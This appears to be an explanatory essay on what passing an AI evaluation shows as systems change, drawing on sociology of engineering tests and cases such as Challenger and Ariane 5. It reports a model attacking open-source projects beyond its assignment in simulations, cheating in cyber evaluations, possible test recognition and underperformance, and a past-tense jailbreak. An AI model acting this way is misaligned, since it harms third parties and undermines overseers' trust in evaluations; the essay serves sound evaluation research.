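# What passing an evaluation can and cannot establish about a changing AI system

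## What does it mean for an AI system to pass an evaluation, and how does the system change afterwards?

Companies that build large AI models, and a few governments, test the models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might act against their users' wishes. The results of these tests, called evaluations, help to determine whether a model goes on sale, who may use it and what protections surround it. An evaluation covers one piece of software at one point in time, but people rely on the result for months afterwards, while the software gains new users and tools, goes through more training and is eventually replaced by a newer model. How far the result still applies depends first on exactly what the testers tested.

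### The tested system

The model behind a chatbot today is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on huge quantities of text and other data, then in shorter rounds that reward useful or acceptable answers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, developers do not know what it can do until they test it, and sometimes still do not know afterwards.

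A model's weights can only be used to answer questions when they run inside a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The report is a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

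Instructions are easier to overlook than anything else around the weights. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source software projects outside its assignment. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when its instructions left open whether it could use the internet. The same model did it in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions forbade internet use. The figures come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

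Performance also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. How much a scaffold helps varies with the model. When the developer Anthropic added a file-based memory for the card game Slay the Spire, it improved the play of its Claude Fable 5 model three times as much as that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The computing budget also affects performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In one, Astra scored 17.5% at its low effort setting and 62.7% at the maximum, though it scored higher at the setting "none" (35.2%) than at low. AISI likewise found that raising the usual caps on computation changes how capable an agent appears and how hard a task it can solve.

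Safeguards can make the largest difference. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse and stop the main model from answering. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. The company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anyone asking whether "the model" is dangerous at hacking therefore has to specify which product they mean.

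The tested system is therefore the exact combination of weights, instructions, tools, computing budget and safeguards that the testers ran. That combination is often not on sale. According to OpenAI, AISI switched off the model's classifiers and gave it live internet access for a cyber evaluation in July 2026, to measure its underlying capabilities. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither of the two models whose conduct drew attention in that evaluation was on sale in that configuration. Testing this way makes sense because a model that cannot do something harmful without its safeguards presumably cannot do it with them either.

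The Fable 5 hacking test used a setup closer to the product, but not identical to it. In the test, the classifiers blocked answers outright, whereas customers get a reply from Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocks an answer. Nobody in the test tried to get round the safeguards, though Anthropic looked for ways to do so in separate exercises.

### What counts as a pass

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations into those that test whether a model can cause extreme harm and those that test whether it would.

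A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system is able to do harmful things. AISI, for instance, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent works alone over many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. Developers compare such results with a threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended real systems, without human help. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model "High". Sol passed in the sense that it stayed below the "Critical" threshold, which does not show that it was harmless.

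An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave when it could act against its developers' or users' intentions. The AISI simulation with the open-source projects is one example. In another, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks and counted the flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra received roughly half as many of these flags as Sol.

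A pass on an alignment evaluation means that the testers saw no bad behaviour, or so little that they felt reassured. How little is reassuring is largely a matter of judgement. Two attacks in 500 runs might satisfy one reader and alarm another, and a system with half as many flags as Sol will reassure only someone who already found Sol acceptable.

How much a pass on an alignment evaluation matters depends on what the model is capable of. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. If a model is below that level, its good conduct matters less for extreme risks. For a more capable model, the case for release has to rest on safeguards and alignment evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues expect alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations.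 They point out that a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is not evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

### How the system changes afterwards

Even when a model's weights stay the same, new users can bring new purposes and techniques that the testers did not have. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. An evaluation from the month of release would have missed this improvement.

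Instructions, tools and safeguards change more often than weights do, because changing them requires no training. For example, Anthropic launched two products in June that share one set of weights. It also planned to give selected biologists a third system with the same weights, Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards left in place.

Further training changes a model's weights. Developers fine-tune a released model (train it a little more on new data) to keep it current without the expense of starting again, and businesses fine-tune models for their own trades. The product's name doesn't reliably show whether the weights have changed. In AISI's test The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) of the model Claude Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier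 checkpoint, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either rate with much confidence. But the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial-control range that no earlier model had passed, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

A modified system is one built from the same model after any such change to its weights, instructions, tools or safeguards. A successor is a later model that has been trained separately or substantially retrained, and it is usually more capable. OpenAI judged that Astra, a successor to Sol, met the "Critical" threshold that Sol had stayed below. The boundary between the two categories is blurry. Shevlane and colleagues suggest measuring the size of a change by the extra training as a share of the original training, or by the improvement on standard benchmarks. Developers and regulators need some such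 measure for their rules on retesting.

The last kind of change happens outside the system. A model released this year may be able to use other companies' models released next year as tools. Society may also turn out to be less resilient to the model's capabilities than people had assumed. Shevlane and colleagues list both among the risks that tests on the model cannot settle.

### Four claims that people rest on a pass

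When somebody cites a passed evaluation, they may be making any of these claims:

1. This is what happened in the test runs.
2. This is how the tested system behaves in use.
3. This is how a modified system behaves.
4. This is how a successor behaves.

The developer of Heron, an invented model, gives it 40 attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, with no safeguards running. Heron never reaches the last machine. The developer also gives it 1,000 simulated office jobs in which it could open confidential files that the work does not require. Reviewers find no case in which it opened one.

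The claim that Heron failed 40 times and left the files alone 1,000 times is about the past. It could be false, because scoring scripts have bugs, reviewers miss things, and cheating can distort scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But someone with the full records can check the claim. Barnett and Thiergart think that without further justified assumptions, evaluators can't infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond what it did in the tests.

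Now the developer sells Heron exactly as tested and announces that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The sociologist Trevor Pinch used the term "projection" for this step from a test result to a claim about the technology in use. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind it: that the testers thought of every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that the testers drew out Heron's best performance (known as elicitation). Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others hold. For example, Heron might be bad at moving through a network but very good at writing emails that persuade employees to hand over passwords. For the office jobs, the developer has to assume that customers' work presents the same sorts of opportunities to misbehave as the simulated work did, and that Heron did not behave well merely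 because it recognised a test.

Next, a hospital connects Heron to a web browser and fine-tunes it on the hospital's own letters. The developer's claim now also depends on the premise that these changes preserved whatever produced the good results. Judging that premise requires knowing why Heron passed. If it failed on the network because it lacked knowledge, a browser might supply that knowledge. If it left the confidential files alone because its instructions told it to, that result may no longer hold once the hospital rewrites the instructions.

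Anthropic relied on a premise of this sort in June 2026. Its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and it inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference seems fair because the two products differ in filters that leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. It would be weaker if they differed in their instructions, as in the case of Astra, which was the same model with and without the prohibition on using the internet.

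Finally, the developer trains Heron 2, which is larger and uses different data, and wants to say that it too will be safe, or at least that any danger will become apparent in time. That claim needs a premise about how abilities and habits develop from one model to the next, which Heron's instructions and filters can't supply. For abilities, Barnett and Thiergart list three things a developer has to assume: that recognisable precursor skills appear before the dangerous ones, that the gap is wide enough for regular testing to catch the precursors first, and that forecasts from present results are accurate. They hold that the first two cannot at present be rigorously justified, and that forecasters have no track record to support the third. They want regulators to halt development where such assumptions lack support, though a reader can accept their list without sharing that conclusion.

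The order of the claims is a rule of thumb. For example, fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could easily be a bigger change than training a successor with nearly the same recipe.

### The evaluation gap

Official concern has centred on whether test results predict how the same, unmodified system will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The statement carries some weight because more than 100 experts contributed to their report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its evidence stops in December 2025.

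Many benchmarks are poor measures of what they are meant to test. Models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or may have already seen the questions in their training data. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the training data had included material from the test, so it built a new test from 20 severe flaws that became known more recently.

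Even a sound benchmark may miss what happens with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. Rerunning the same benchmarks after the fine-tuning would not have revealed the increase in errors. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses, but they do not report how often.

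Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. In one example from the report, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Test results can overstate or understate what a system can do, so testers can't correct for the gap by always adjusting in the same direction. Tests of usefulness tend to overstate it. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent whose code worked but needed substantial human repair before a real project could use it. They also cite experienced programmers who believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the main concern is that a score will understate what the system could do if someone else used it. Models sometimes underperform in evaluations, and scores depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, so Bengio and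 colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task.

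## How do engineering tests come to count as proof?

Engineers in older industries face the same gap between a test and the conditions of use, but they usually settle what a test result means for use without much argument. In the 1980s a few sociologists, most of them working in Britain, began to ask how engineers do this. The sociologists had already studied how scientists decide that an experiment has worked, and as Marres and Stark recount in *Put to the Test* (2020), they saw tests as technology's equivalent of laboratory experiments.

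### Projection and the judgement beneath it

The title of Trevor Pinch's 1993 article, "Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!", comes from what people say into a microphone before a speech. Someone says a few words in an empty hall, hears them from the loudspeakers and concludes that the audience will hear the speaker. This conclusion is a projection, which holds if the sound check resembles the speech in the respects that matter. It may fail if the speaker stands a metre further back or a full hall absorbs the sound. In Pinch's account, every projection depends on a similarity judgement, the belief that the two situations are alike enough.

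The judgement can be quite casual. For *Testing in the Wild*, Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville watched four programmers and a manager at a small company check whether a new server could message many mobile devices at once. The programmers guessed that their customer had about 1,000 users. Each of the five people present had a computer imitate 1,000 connections, so the total of 5,000 depended partly on how many people were in the room. When that worked, they decided to double it. The result applies to the customer's users only if 1,000 imitation connections from an office computer load a server the way 1,000 real devices do.

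Every test resembles real use in some ways and differs from it in others, and people need knowledge from outside the test data, such as theory, experience or further tests, to judge which differences matter. A critic can therefore accept every number in a test report and still reject its conclusion by arguing that a particular difference matters. For instance, jet engine makers fire dead birds into a running engine, and a critic can question whether those birds are enough like the ones an engine would hit in flight.

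Pinch sorted tests by when they happen. Engineers do prospective testing before a technology goes into use, and project from the results to how it will perform. They do current testing on a technology already in service, and project from the results to how the whole technology is working. They do retrospective testing after something has gone wrong, and project back to what must have happened.

### The O-rings of the Challenger

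Pinch's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, but one of Challenger's joints leaked.

The prospective tests began years before the first flight. In 1977 the boosters' maker, Thiokol, filled a casing with water under pressure and found that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, so they squeezed the rings less tightly. Engineers disagreed about what this implied for a real launch. Thiokol's engineers thought it would not matter, while some at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center thought it would. Thiokol also fired complete motors horizontally on the ground. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later criticised these firings, because the boosters stand upright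 at launch and nobody had required the test motors to match the flight ones.

Once the shuttle was flying, engineers did current testing by recovering the boosters from the sea and inspecting the rings. On several flights, hot gas had eroded a ring. To find out how much erosion a ring could withstand, engineers cut into some rings and put them under pressure. A ring held until the cut was about three times as deep as the erosion they had seen, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Their projection treated a clean workshop cut as similar to a groove that burning gas might still be deepening. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the designers had intended no erosion at all. He thought any erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that nobody could infer safety from it.

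On the night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting until the rings would be at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the temperature on the coldest earlier launch, after which inspectors had found the worst soot leakage past a ring. The evidence was mixed. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. In one set of bench tests, the seals had not leaked even at 30°F. In another, a squeezed ring at 50°F had failed to spring back into contact with the metal within ten minutes, though the apparatus lacked the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place in a real joint. How dangerous the cold looked depended on which of these flights and tests most resembled the next day's launch. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched with the joint at roughly 28°F.

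At a televised hearing afterwards, Feynman clamped a piece of O-ring, put it in iced water, released it and showed that it was slow to recover its shape. This retrospective test was very persuasive, but it too required a judgement of similarity, because a piece of rubber in a glass of iced water is very different from a rocket joint at ignition.

Pinch later retold the story with the sociologist Harry Collins. According to *The Naked Launch*, UNC Charlotte course notes on their chapter, they thought it wrong to criticise engineers for falling short of absolute certainty. *The Naked Launch* also warns that anyone can defeat any analogy by demanding that the two things be identical rather than similar.

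### From Kwajalein to the Soviet Union

In his essay "From Kwajalein to Armageddon?" (1989) and his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie examined how Americans came to know, or believe, how accurate their long-range missiles were. Nobody could check the projection from test results to wartime accuracy without fighting a nuclear war.

The US Air Force fired missiles without nuclear warheads from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Instruments recorded where each dummy warhead came down, and the missile radioed back readings from its guidance system in flight. Analysts summarized the misses as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads should fall. Strategists cared a great deal about CEP because, by a standard rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy a buried silo grows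 in proportion to Y^(2/3) / CEP², where Y is the explosive yield. Halving the CEP therefore increases that power as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

The critics accepted that the missiles came down close to their targets at Kwajalein, but disputed that this showed how accurate they would be in a war. Wartime missiles would fly north over the Arctic, a route along which the United States had never fired one. The earth's gravity pulls slightly differently there, and the missiles would come down through unfamiliar weather. Crews would launch them at short notice from silos on the Great Plains, whereas the test missiles were first moved to California, where specialists prepared them. Engineers had also spent years refining the guidance over the same stretch of ocean, and had perhaps tuned it to that test range.

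Defenders answered with more evidence. Satellites had mapped the earth's gravity, so engineers could correct for it on any route. Analysts used readings radioed back in flight to trace misses to particular components, then put these errors into a mathematical model that they could run for a northern trajectory. Their projections were therefore based on an understanding of the missile as well as on where test shots had splashed down at Kwajalein. This seems a much better argument than just saying that the tests went well, but critics could still ask how anyone knew that the model was complete.

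MacKenzie observed that people routinely accept most test results as fact, and he held that logic and reality are not enough to explain why. In a passage that Marres and Stark quote, he attributed the rest to "the consensual practices of groups of accredited practitioners". Engineers share conventions about what counts as adequate testing, and people accept the results as long as nobody with standing in the field challenges those conventions.

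People used doubts about missile guidance to argue for bombers with crews, radio guidance, larger warheads, and cancelling the MX missile. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), a short commentary on MacKenzie's book, highlights his list of these aims. Having such a motive does not make an argument wrong, but it helps to explain why engineers spent so much effort on judging whether missile tests were similar enough to real use, and left other similarity judgements alone for decades.

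MacKenzie also noticed a pattern in who doubted the accuracy figures. The people who produced the figures knew about the awkward corrections behind them and were fairly uncertain. Outsiders who distrusted the missile programme or backed a rival technology were uncertain too. The most confident people were loyal to the programme and used its figures without producing them. Uncertainty plotted against distance from the work dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough". He sketched the curve without measuring it, so it remains a good hunch. If the pattern carries over to AI, the firmest believers in a passed evaluation will be the executives and officials who cite it but had no part in running it.

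### The experimenter's regress

Projection starts from a test result, and Collins raised a problem with the result itself. His main case was Joseph Weber's report, around 1970, that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To tell whose detectors were good, the physicists had to know whether there were any waves strong enough to detect, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Collins and Pinch extend it to technology in *The Golem at Large*, where they argue that nobody can be sure a test was done properly without knowing what the correct outcome should be.

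According to a Cardiff University page on Collins's work, the dispute ended around 1975 for everyone except Weber and his supporters. At first, physicists with null results could say only that there might be no gravitational waves or that they might lack the skill to detect them. Then Richard Garwin published a flatly negative verdict, and others followed. On this account, physicists ended the dispute by making up their minds. The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that they had good reasons for their decision. They had fed known pulses of energy into their detectors to check that the detectors registered them. They had also found that Weber had reported simultaneous signals from two recordings made about four hours apart.

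Franklin's reply narrows the problem considerably. The regress is worst where nobody can check the test separately, and Collins and Pinch themselves say that nobody now disputes how voltmeters work. Many AI evaluations are more like Weber's bars than voltmeters. When the invented model Heron fails 40 times to break into a simulated network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have had the skill to draw it out.

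People can dispute an outcome even when it ought to be obvious, such as whether a missile destroyed a warhead. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews fired 159 Patriot missiles at 47 incoming Iraqi Scuds. The reported success rate fell from 100% during the war to 60% and then 25%, and by April 1992 the claim was down to one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and maybe one in Israel. Collins and Pinch explain that the lowest figures count only the Scuds that investigators could be confident a Patriot had destroyed, so the true number may have been higher. A success rate alone doesn't show whether the remaining Patriots failed or their successes just couldn't be confirmed.

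### Experiments and demonstrations

Collins also distinguished experiments from demonstrations, which Rooksby and colleagues describe as the difference between "trying" (probing the limits of a technology) and "showing" (letting an audience watch it pass). People running an experiment don't know how it will come out, whereas people staging a demonstration usually have a very good idea because they have already tried the technology in private.

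Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in thick metal flasks, which made the public uneasy. On 17 July 1984, the Board crashed a train into a flask at 100 miles per hour in front of 2,000 spectators and live television cameras. The flask survived with minimal damage. Straight afterwards, the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that if people weren't convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted in Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*, 2002).

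In the CEGB's brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the Board wrote that it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence", which is a fair description. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, the organisers used a specially made wagon, laid on its side with its wheel assemblies detached as if they had come off in a derailment. A critic could argue that with the wheels attached, the wagon might have dug in and held the flask in place against the blow. The Board's engineers could reply that they had turned the flask's lid towards the locomotive and lined up the wheels and tow-hook to do the most damage to the lid bolts.

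The better evidence came from tests that hardly anyone watched. *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* (Blythe, Hart and colleagues) describes more than a hundred of them over about four years. International regulations required a flask to survive a 9-metre fall onto a rigid target. The flask lands at only about 30 miles per hour, and members of the public had complained that real accidents could be much faster. Measured by peak force on the flask, though, the regulation drop was more than twice as severe as the train crash that convinced viewers (75 meganewtons against 29), because a locomotive crumples and a rigid target doesn't.

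Tso, Vince and Young (2007) say in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* that the footage left viewers with a lasting picture of a "worst case" accident, while the rest of the programme is less well remembered. Marshall was probably right about collisions, but his audience had been given a poor reason to believe him, and no reason to think that the flask would survive a long fire.

### When the test changes the setting

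In all of these cases, the test happens in one place and the use in another. Marres and Stark argue that companies now run tests within ordinary life and change it as they do so. One of their examples is Waze, a navigation app. When a traffic jam is forming, the app directs most drivers around it but sends some into it to measure how bad it is. Those drivers are both users and test subjects, usually without knowing it, and Waze can change the conditions at any time.

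A company that tests on its actual customers doesn't have to guess whether a laboratory resembles real use. But its results may go out of date quickly, because the company keeps changing the setting they describe, partly in response to those same results.

Marres and Stark are also interested in what tests lead to. When the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1950s, a citizens' group in St Louis responded with a test of its own. It collected almost 15,000 baby teeth in the first year, and the project found four times as much radioactive strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1954 as in those of children born in 1951. Outsiders find it harder to run such counter-tests on an online platform, because the company controls access. After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Facebook tightened its rules for outside software, and several research tools stopped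 working. People can mistake a similarity judgement that nobody is able to challenge for one that has survived a challenge.

### Is a pass more than an agreement?

These studies can make a pass seem like only a social agreement, because every pass needs a similarity judgement that the data never dictate. Schuster (2020), in *An Introduction to the History and Social Studies of Science*, comes close to this view when he calls the outcome of a test a human value judgement that emerges in "a relevant group of judges", though he insists that this does not make science bad or wrong.

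The argument is stronger than engineers may like to admit, because evidence that a test resembles use comes from further tests, which need similarity judgements of their own. Eventually people stop asking for more evidence. MacKenzie thought that critics could always question a test again, and the missile dispute supports his view.

But that conclusion goes too far, because data can count for or against a similarity judgement without dictating it. Blythe and colleagues built model flasks at several scales to test whether small ones behave like full-size ones. The solid metal shock absorbers scaled well, but welded plate structures did not, because their welds tore differently at different sizes. The gaps between lid and body, an obvious place for a leak to start, also scaled poorly in simple test boxes. The engineers worked for an organisation that wanted to hear that models were adequate,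 yet they reported these exceptions, which agreement alone seems unlikely to explain.

The Challenger case is also awkward for the strong reading. The managers who approved the launch agreed, and if a pass were nothing more than agreement, it would make no sense to say that they got it wrong. The evidence did look mixed on the night, and a defender of the strong reading can answer that calling the decision wrong is hindsight. But it was already clear that the launch would be some 25°F colder than any before it. Extending a judgement that far beyond experience is riskier than applying it within the range already flown, regardless of what the people on the telephone call agreed.

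The sociologists themselves don't hold the strong view consistently either. Loukissas notes that MacKenzie accepts that "the material world cannot simply be shaped at will", and complains that MacKenzie's own findings would otherwise be as baseless as those of the people he studied. Collins and Pinch deny outright that one person's opinion on a technical matter is as good as another's. In their account of the Chernobyl fallout in Cumbria, the official experts went wrong, while local farmers with no certificates already knew about differences that mattered, such as the habits of the sheep and how water ran on the fells. Collins later made expertise the centre of his work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, he and Evans ask how far a say in technical decisions should extend beyond accredited experts.

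People have to agree that a test resembles actual use before its result can count as a pass, and they can have good or bad reasons for agreeing. Their reasons are better if someone has tested the resemblance in a way that could have proved them wrong, and if people who know the conditions of use have had a real chance to object.

### The sociology of AI tests

Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, suggested that MacKenzie's ideas about accuracy might apply to AI. Grill has since brought this tradition to AI in *Constructing Capabilities*, a 2024 conference paper. He argues that a model's "capabilities" are "contested constructions", which companies, researchers and journalists build up through scores, demonstrations and publicity, rather than fixed quantities that a benchmark measures. When Google launched its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023,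 it reported a "general" capability of 90%, against 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. The figure was a score on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so calling it "general" was a bold projection.

Grill also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", meaning that they depend on who is using the model and how. For example, one person used ChatGPT to correctly identify an illness that doctors had been unable to diagnose, but someone with different symptoms and a different prompt might get nonsense. This fits the idea that testers evaluate a whole system rather than the model alone, and it counts the user as part of that system.

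Grill's main complaint is that the companies with the most to gain from a good result also control access to the models and much of the infrastructure for testing them, and that they rely on cheap or unpaid work by researchers, contractors and users. He worked from public materials and earlier research, so his paper is stronger as an account of incentives than as evidence that any particular score is wrong. He also objects that benchmarks contain errors and that models may have memorised the answers. Those objections make sense only if some tests are better than others, so in practice he takes the weaker reading.

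Most of Grill's examples involve companies overstating what a model can do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, companies have an incentive to understate it, because a low score lets them put the product on sale. His worry about control still applies there. Grill is less convincing about danger. He cites critics who say that testing for existential risks diverts attention to unlikely harms. That complaint is harder to sustain for severe risks generally now that OpenAI has judged GPT-6 Astra to meet its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity.

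Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI evaluations stand in for technical standards that nobody has written. By a technical standard they mean an agreed way of doing something, which experts work out together and a recognised body usually approves. Other industries settle on a standard and then evaluate products against it, whereas in AI the evaluations come first. A company can release a test on its own, without deliberation or balanced representation, and policymakers may still treat the result as though it came out of such a process. Because there are many tests and little agreement about which are good, a company can also pick the ones that suit it.

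Abdu and Jacobs draw their evidence largely from how companies and governments talk. In June 2025, for example, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put evaluations at the centre of its work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aircraft and cars, and called for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs take his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation, but he was also admitting that nobody had yet done for AI what the flask engineers did for their models. Examples like these show that people blur evaluations and standards together, but not how many decisions would have gone differently if people had kept them apart.

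Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and want experts in the harms at issue, and the people affected, to have a say in both. They admit that powerful firms have captured standards bodies too, and they doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. The flask tests give another reason for doubt. The 9-metre drop was already an international standard when the Board began its project, but the engineers still had to measure the forces to find out whether the drop resembled a railway accident.

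## When have passed tests failed to predict what happened in use?

Some organisations, unlike the flask engineers, have relied on a passed test without checking how well it resembled real use, and later learned that one of the test's assumptions was false. Investigators or the companies have documented six such cases in detail, three from engineering and three from AI.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines' main weapon was the Mark 14 torpedo. The designers wanted it to run under an enemy ship, where a secret magnetic exploder would sense the steel hull and set off the warhead. A contact exploder served as a backup in case the torpedo hit the ship's side.

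The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance tested this weapon as cheaply as it could. A torpedo cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and few people would risk destroying one. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Bureau declared the development a success after two live shots, one of which had failed. In other tests, the torpedo carried an exercise head with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) explains that testers counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the target ship.

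In the first weeks of fighting around Luzon in the Philippines, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships, a count that Matthews takes from a television documentary. The Bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, had torpedoes fired through fishing nets, and the holes suggested that they were running about 11 feet deeper than set. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, roughly a year's production. The Bureau criticised Lockwood's method, then ran its own tests and in August accepted that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep.

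A history published by the Naval Submarine League gives two reasons for the deep running. The first is that live warheads were heavier than the test heads, so armed torpedoes ran deeper. The Bureau knew this by early 1942 and thought it explained an error of four feet.

The other reason was that the torpedo's depth gear and the recorder used to check it had nearly the same error. The Mark 14 found its depth by measuring water pressure at its skin. Water rushing past a moving torpedo changes that pressure, and near the tail, where the sensor was, the pressure was too low. The depth gear responded as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down. The testers should have seen this on their depth recorder, but the recorder also measured water pressure, and the flow around its position in the test head lowered the pressure by almost the same amount. It therefore showed the intended depth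 while the torpedo ran deep. Checking the recorder in a tank wouldn't have helped, because the error disappears in still water. Firing a torpedo through a fishing net avoids the error, because the height of the hole doesn't depend on a pressure reading.

Correcting the depth exposed another fault. The magnetic exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, and it worked best where the earth's field points steeply downwards. At the torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, the field slopes at about 60 degrees, but near the equator it is almost level. Captains reported torpedoes that exploded early or not at all. The Pacific Fleet switched the device off in June 1943, although it had probably helped to sink many ships by then.

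With the magnetic exploder turned off, the crews depended on the contact exploder, and many torpedoes hit their targets without exploding. The same mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots, a square hit produced nearly twice the force, which bent the pins that guided the firing pin. Glancing hits produced less force, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Lockwood's crews discovered this by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii. The repairs were easy once people knew the cause, and the Navy kept the Mark 14 until 1980.

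The false premise here was that the test torpedo was similar enough to the one used in the war. The test torpedo had a different weight and no working exploder, and the instrument that measured its depth had the same flaw as the weapon.

### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996 the new European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Both of its guidance units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement, had shut down. They were nearly identical to units already flying successfully on Ariane 4. The inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reconstructed the failure in detail in its report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*.

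The units contained a routine for aligning them on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. This had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but its engineers left it in, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

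The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. Programmers had examined seven conversions that might fail this way. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer, after reasoning that those values would stay within safe limits, as they did on Ariane 4's path.

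When the conversion failed, the software shut down the whole unit. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where switching to a spare makes sense, but the spare ran the same program and had already stopped for the same reason. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

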